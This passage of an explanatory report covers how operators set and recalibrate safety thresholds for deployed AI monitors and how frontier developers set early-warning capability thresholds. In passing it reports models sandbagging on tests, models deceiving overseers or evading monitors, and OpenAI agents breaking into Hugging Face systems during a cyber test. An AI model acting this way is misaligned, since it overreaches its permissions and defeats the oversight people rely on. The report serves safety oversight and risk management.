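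The method resembles a series of bets against the claim that all is well. For Example B, the claim is that the auditors find at least 60% of hidden answers. The evidence starts at 1. A miss multiplies it by 1.5 and a find multiplies it by 2/3. If the true success rate is 60%, the average factor is:

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1

So the evidence doesn't grow on average while the claim is true. Suppose the operator raises an alarm and stops when the evidence reaches 20. If the claim is true, the average evidence at the end can't exceed 1, so the chance that the evidence has reached 20 can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds for any number of readings. For a false-alarm limit of α, the operator sets the alarm level at 1/α.

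With these factors, the evidence passes 20 when misses outnumber finds by eight, so the rule is the earlier running count without its floor at zero. At a success rate of exactly 60%, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is 3.9%, however long the test runs. However, it responds slowly after a long good period. The cumulative-sum test reacts quickly at any time, but its chance of a false alarm keeps growing. As a compromise, an operator can restart the anytime-valid test every quarter, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per quarter.

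Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply such a test to robots and other controlled systems in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a learned danger score that should not rise on average from one step to the next, and it supports a claim about how likely the system is to stay safe. At each step, the monitor multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ × (change in the score). It sets λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the change. An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the robot's behaviour, but does not necessarily mean that an accident is close. The false-alarm limit applies to each episode, so a 5% limit could mean up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 episodes. In a test on a learned robot controller, the calculation averaged 0.43 milliseconds per step.

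### Deciding which cases to label

Both tests need labels, and a company can afford to label only a small share of live cases. This delays the first evidence of a problem. If the operator labels every 100th case, a problem that starts just after a labelled case goes unobserved for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that any rule that chooses what to label using only its past labels must have a delay of this kind, and that using unlabelled inputs can remove the delay when the harmful change also alters the inputs. Cao's method starts intensive labelling when it detects a shift in the inputs, but raises an alarm only on the basis of the labels.

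The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm in the income task. Each method could label 0.5% of cases in normal times, and the combined method split this budget equally.

| Change | Past labels only | Input trigger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota: inputs change and errors rise to 27.8% | 6,800 | 1,225 | 1,253 |
| Inputs stay the same and errors rise to 27.0% | 8,417 | over 171,000 | 16,151 |

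Even with every case labelled, detecting the South Dakota change would have taken 878 cases, so the input trigger came close to the best possible. When the inputs stayed the same, the trigger had nothing to react to, and in 316 of 500 runs it raised no alarm within 200,000 cases. The combined method is more sensible for a company that can't predict which kind of change it will face.

Harmless shifts made the input trigger request far more labels than budgeted. After the switch to data from Washington, where the model's errors fell, the trigger requested labels for 99.85% of cases. That is about 199,700 labels in 200,000 cases, compared with the 1,000 expected under the 0.5% budget. The budget held only for traffic like California's, and nothing limited the number of requests once the traffic changed. In a second task, on travel times, a harmless shift to data from Alaska had the same effect.

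To reduce labelling, Cao had the monitor adopt the new traffic as its reference once the labels gave strong evidence that the error rate was below its limit. In the Washington test, labelling then fell to 1.9% of cases overall and 0.4% in the second half. The monitor kept the evidence behind the alarm unchanged when it switched references, so accepting the new traffic as normal did not erase signs of harm. Cao evaluated this remedy only on the income task.

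These experiments used census data and error rates between about 15% and 44%. A chatbot that gives one harmful answer in 1,000 would need far more labels, so these case counts don't apply to it. A harmless shift would probably still lead to a lot of labeling, because the trigger causes it however rare errors are.

### A fresh random audit in each window

An operator can also stop relying on old calibration data and calibrate again on a random sample of current cases. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, does this for power grids. Grid operators need to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. A full simulation of every possible loss is slow, so operators use a quick estimate to decide which cases to skip. Manoharan's method works in windows, each usually covering one control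 decision:

1. Draw a random sample of cases without looking at their scores, and simulate them fully.
2. Use the sample to set a skip threshold by the high-probability method described earlier, so that the share of dangerous cases among those skipped stays within the limit.
3. Simulate every case above that threshold and skip the rest.

The method assumes only that the sample is random and that the full simulation is correct. Its guarantee holds despite any shift between windows because it uses no data from earlier windows. A poor quick estimate increases the number of simulations but does not invalidate the guarantee.

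The hardest test used a grid model with 1,354 nodes and a limit of 15% dangerous cases among those skipped.

| Method | Dangerous cases among those skipped | Cases simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Skip whatever the quick estimate calls safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same with a 10% safety buffer | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold calibrated on past data | 67.1% | almost none |
| Fresh audit in each window | 1.1% | 47% |

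The 10% buffer made no useful difference because the quick estimate gave many of the dangerous cases a score that suggested no overload at all. The fresh audit detected this and sent nearly half the cases for simulation.

To support a 5% limit at 90% confidence, the operator needs at least 45 audited cases, none with a violation. At 95% confidence, the minimum is 59, as in Example A. If the guarantee has to hold in all 52 weeks of a year at once, the operator can divide the 5% chance of error by 52, which raises the minimum to 136 cases a week.

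Example B already has a fresh random audit every week, so its trip keeps working if the traffic changes, as long as the auditors still find 60% of harmful answers. That 60% is an assumption, as is Manoharan's correct simulation.

The method doesn't suit Example A because harmful sessions are too rare. They make up one session in 10,000, and the limit allows at most 5% of them to pass, so at most five sessions in a million may be harmful and pass. To confirm that from random samples, the company would have to audit about 600,000 sessions, or six days of its entire traffic, without finding a harmful one that passed.

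### Selective audits with spot checks

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, limit the same quantity as Example A, the share of errors that nobody catches. In terms of a risk score, an expert reviews every case that reaches the threshold and spot-checks a random share of those below it. The threshold then moves according to what the reviews find. With a 5% limit, a 5% spot-check rate and a step size of 0.01, the rule works as follows:

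- An error found by a spot check lowers the threshold by 0.18.
- An error found at or above the threshold raises it by 0.0005.
- A case that turns out to be harmless leaves it unchanged.

The first movement is so large because each error found by a 5% spot check represents about 20 errors below the threshold. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of missed errors approaches the limit without any assumption about the data, even if an adversary chooses the cases. They assume, however, that reviewers recognise every error they see and correct it in time. In experiments that included screening harmful requests to language models, the method kept errors under control with much less reviewing than the alternatives.

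The guarantee becomes useful only after many errors. It bounds the distance between the expected share of missed errors and the limit by:

(1/step size + 1/spot-check rate) / expected number of errors

With the values above, the numerator is 120, so the company would need 12,000 harmful sessions to get within one percentage point. At ten a day, that would take more than three years. Spot-checking 5% of 100,000 daily sessions would require about 5,000 reviews a day, while the reviewer in Example A can handle 288. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, and offer a variant for that case that measures error differently.

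### When to move a threshold

The checks described so far lead to different actions.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The monitor or agent has a new version, or replayed sessions score outside the tolerance | Recalibrate and repeat the tests done before launch |
| The inputs have shifted and nobody has labelled the new cases | Leave the trip alone and label a random sample of the new traffic |
| The inputs have shifted, but labels show that harm is within the limit | Update the shift detector's reference and leave the trip alone |
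| Labels show more misses than the margin allowed for | Lower the trip at once, then recalibrate |
| False trips are frequent, with no new evidence about misses | Leave the trip alone and improve the monitor |

Recalibration needs new labelled cases. Leong tried to avoid collecting them by giving more weight to old cases that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the weight calculation separated old from new traffic so completely that every old case got the same minimum weight, so the adjustment had no effect and gave no warning of this. Simplifying the data first helped on one kind of shift, but Leong did not repeat that measurement on the others.

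A company should accept weaker evidence for lowering the trip than for raising it, because a trip that is too low for two weeks interrupts some sessions, while one that is too high lets harm through until recalibration is finished. Suppose the hidden answers in Example B show that the auditors' success rate has fallen to 40%. With 200,000 audited answers a week, the trip was at 102 finds, but auditors would now find only 80 on average from a chatbot at its hard limit. The old trip would miss about 99% of weeks at the limit. The operator can cut that to about 5% the same day by lowering the trip to 66 finds. If the monitor no longer ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, a lower trip won't help, and the company should restrict the system instead.

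Frequent trips, by contrast, create pressure to raise the trip. Suppose the number of sessions stopped in Example A doubles after the accountants arrive. Harmless payroll exports may be getting higher scores, or there may be more thefts. Reviewers can find out which by examining the stopped sessions, but even if nearly all of them are harmless, the company can't infer how many thefts score below the trip. The new customers may have raised the scores of harmless sessions and lowered those of harmful ones. Recalibrating to reduce false alarms can then make the monitor miss many more thefts. The jailbreak detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught far fewer attacks after it was recalibrated this way.

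Small concessions can also add up, as instrument drift does when technicians don't reset the setpoint. If the company raised the trip by 0.02 after each of five complaints, the trip would go from 0.35 to 0.45. About 95% of quiet thefts would then pass, and these make up 6.7% of all harmful sessions, which is over the 5% limit.

To justify a higher trip threshold, the company needs the same evidence as for the original one, taken from current traffic. It needs at least 59 harmful sessions with none scoring below the new threshold, or 179 if it still allows for such low-scoring sessions to become three times as common. It can adjust the alarm threshold more freely to match the number of reviewers, as long as the trip threshold above it stays fixed and people still have time to respond. If the company can't find enough harmful sessions, it can still reduce interruptions by having a second model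 check paused sessions, or by correcting the monitor's instructions and recalibrating it.

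## Early-warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The thresholds discussed so far apply to systems in use. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, also set thresholds for the model itself, to learn before release whether it could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. The monitored variable is the model's performance on tests, and the hard limit is a capability that the developer's safeguards can't yet handle. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for such capabilities. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, under most of these frameworks, companies use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

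### What the margin has to cover

A test can understate a model's ability if the testers don't draw it out fully. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time, so testers who allow one attempt will measure a much lower success rate than a persistent attacker would achieve. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some tests in the first year of its policy lacked basic techniques such as repeated attempts or step-by-step reasoning, though it thought a large underestimate unlikely. A model may also hold back during a test (sandbagging). In that case, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for either a test method that overcomes the sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability.

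The model can also become more capable after the test, when people fine-tune it or connect it to better tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative tests because outsiders may work much harder than the testers to draw out a capability. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect others to put in significantly more effort than it does.

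The margin also has to cover progress between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Tests were due at every fourfold increase, so a model just short of the warning threshold at one test could be four times further on at the next, still a factor of 1.5 away from the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a ninefold increase a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, the buffer would last about five.

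Finally, the developer needs time to build safeguards. Example C, with invented numbers, combines all four allowances. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose a developer's safeguards can't handle a model with a time horizon of 40 hours on cyberattack tasks, and the horizon doubles every four months.

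| Allowance | Factor |
|---|---|
| Outsiders draw out more ability than the testers did | 1.5 |
| Later tools and fine-tuning | 1.5 |
| Three months between tests and five months to build safeguards | 4 |
| All together | 9 |

The alert threshold is 40/9, or about 4.4 hours. This calculation follows the growth-rate rule for alarms, but it divides by factors instead of subtracting because the horizon grows by doubling. The first two errors always make the model look safer than it is, so the developer counts them in full, as reactor calculations do with biases.

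If the horizon doubled every two months instead, the alert threshold would drop to 1.1 hours. If the developer built the safeguards in advance, the threshold could rise to 10.6 hours, because the margin would only have to cover the three months between tests. Pausing development at the alert would have the same effect, since the model would stop improving while the developer built the safeguards.

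### Three companies' thresholds

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than these levels, though it gives no figure for the distance, to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and the company prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the experts judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but doing it every time would soon eliminate the early warning.

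In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its Frontier Safety Framework for harm that is significant but not severe. One applies to models with enough stealth and situational awareness that they might undermine human control. These levels have their own safeguards, so they are limits set below the critical levels rather than alert thresholds, although a model that reaches one may also be approaching a critical level. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes them but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement.

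Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It argues that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the thresholds now work mainly as alarms, and people decide whether to pause. The current policy has no numerical margin.

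OpenAI's framework uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. If OpenAI hasn't yet specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it has to halt further development. High therefore also serves as an alarm for Critical. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI says it will need to have made significant progress on preparations for Critical by the time a model reaches High. The definitions of the levels don't include a numerical margin.

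### What happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Astra

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for the critical cyber level without reaching the level itself. The company thought a revised model might reach the level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

OpenAI had less time with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments.

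| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| February | Releases the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August | Says it can't rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Says it has paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run after putting new safety requirements in place |
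| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |

The August decision was a precautionary classification, in which a developer applies a level's safeguards because it can't show that the model is below that level. Like a guard band, this puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. But Astra probably already had the capability, since OpenAI confirmed it 25 days later, so the alert gave little or no warning. The High classification in February was the more useful early warning. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since then.

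OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. The pause was partly a response to an incident in July, when other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test.

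OpenAI also introduced an urgent alert to staff when its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

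### When a model outgrows the test

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could handle. It can also overstate the model's ability, because the model may have seen the published flaws during training. To address this, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI based its designation on all of this evidence.

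METR's time horizons have a similar ceiling. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need both shorter and longer tasks. If the model completes most of even the longest tasks, they have to extrapolate.

Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours, and the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. If the model completes eight of the ten, its odds at 16 hours are 4 to 1. Two more doublings bring the odds to even, so the estimated horizon is 64 hours.

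| Longest tasks completed | Odds of success | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 37 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 4 to 1 | 64 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 9 to 1 | 144 hours |

With a hard limit of 40 hours, as in Example C, one task more or less could decide whether the model appears to exceed it. The assumption about the odds matters just as much, and the test can't check it beyond 16 hours.

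A test at its ceiling can support a claim that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours, but it can't provide the upper bound needed to show that the model is below a 40-hour limit. The developer then has to build a harder test or treat the model as if it had crossed the limit. The alert threshold of 4.4 hours in Example C is well within the test's range, but it only helps if the developer acts on it before its models exceed that range.

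### Do some thresholds come too late?

The companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research differ widely.

| Company | Threshold for faster AI research | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the normal rate, observed or expected, plausibly because of AI | A strong safety argument, with a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, or a superhuman research agent | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
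| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A safety case before public release or high-risk internal use |

The objection to a fivefold threshold is that the developer may have lost control of events by the time it applies. If "several months" means four, the developer will already have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. A twofold threshold would come earlier, but how much earlier depends on how quickly research accelerates. If the speed-up doubles every six months, it would rise from twofold to fivefold in about eight months, and in that time the developer would make about 26 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. Safeguards that take a year to build would be late under either threshold, but much later under the fivefold one.

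In OpenAI's defence, the fivefold speed-up is not its only trigger. A superhuman research agent would count as Critical at any speed, and a model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. A false trip at Critical would also be especially disruptive, because Critical has the most severe consequence of the three thresholds. A twofold speed-up is harder than a fivefold one to distinguish from the effects of more staff or computing power.

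Anthropic has revised its twofold threshold twice since February 2026 and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the latest revision, a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the trend might continue. But suppose other sources of progress fall to half their old rate while AI doubles the total. Overall progress would look normal, and if the other sources recovered, it would jump to twice the normal rate with no earlier alert.

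The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises similar, moderate concerns about OpenAI's thresholds, especially for cyber, and criticises the framework for not stating how much assurance safeguards must provide. The Hugging Face breach lends some support to these concerns, because it happened before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical. However, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. Its monitoring at the time didn't cover every training run and test in which models used tools. Wider use of existing safeguards might therefore have helped more than a lower Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework.

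### Should the margin be a number?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

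Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the highest acceptable risk as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then work out which test results call for which safeguards, adding a safety margin because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Their scores assess what companies had written down by 2025, which may differ from what the companies do.

Developers reply that they don't know enough to give exact numbers. When Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, it said the science of testing was too immature to predict the right size confidently. It also admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but accepted that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

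Fixed numbers can also have side effects. Anthropic found that a three-month testing interval led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months.

These are good reasons to distrust an exact margin, but a developer could still publish a bounding estimate, as reactor engineers do. The factor of 1.5 for later tools in Example C is a guess, but a reviewer could compare it with how much previous models improved in the year after release. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether "marginally earlier" means a month or a year.

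### Finer precursor thresholds

Developers can gain time by adding thresholds for precursor capabilities, which a model will probably acquire before the dangerous one. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps that must all succeed, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each one.

| Success rate at each step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
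| 90% | 59% |

A developer that tested only the whole attack would see little sign of danger until the model was good at every step, after which the success rate would rise quickly. Testing each step separately would reveal the progress earlier.

Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. In 2025 it had a separate threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research, which its current policy omits. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as a precaution.

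Some precursors matter because they weaken the safeguards. OpenAI studies whether models can deceive overseers or sabotage controls, and if a model at High or Critical can do so, the case for its safeguards must account for this. In Example C, the 40-hour limit could become too high if the model learned to evade the developer's monitors, even with no change in its cyber skills.

Early thresholds can also cause false alarms. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that the abilities it had originally specified didn't call for such safeguards, so reaching them would now only prompt more testing and faster preparation. A precursor threshold should therefore start with a cheap response and leave the expensive ones for later thresholds. In Example C, the developer could use three:

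| Time horizon | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Test every month instead of every three months |
| 6.3 hours | Start building the safeguards |
| 15 hours | Pause development unless the safeguards are ready |

With monthly tests, the developer can wait until its models reach 6.3 hours instead of 4.4 before it starts building safeguards, because less progress can go unnoticed between tests. The third threshold is close to METR's 16-hour ceiling, so the developer would also need to start work on longer test tasks well before its models reached 15 hours.
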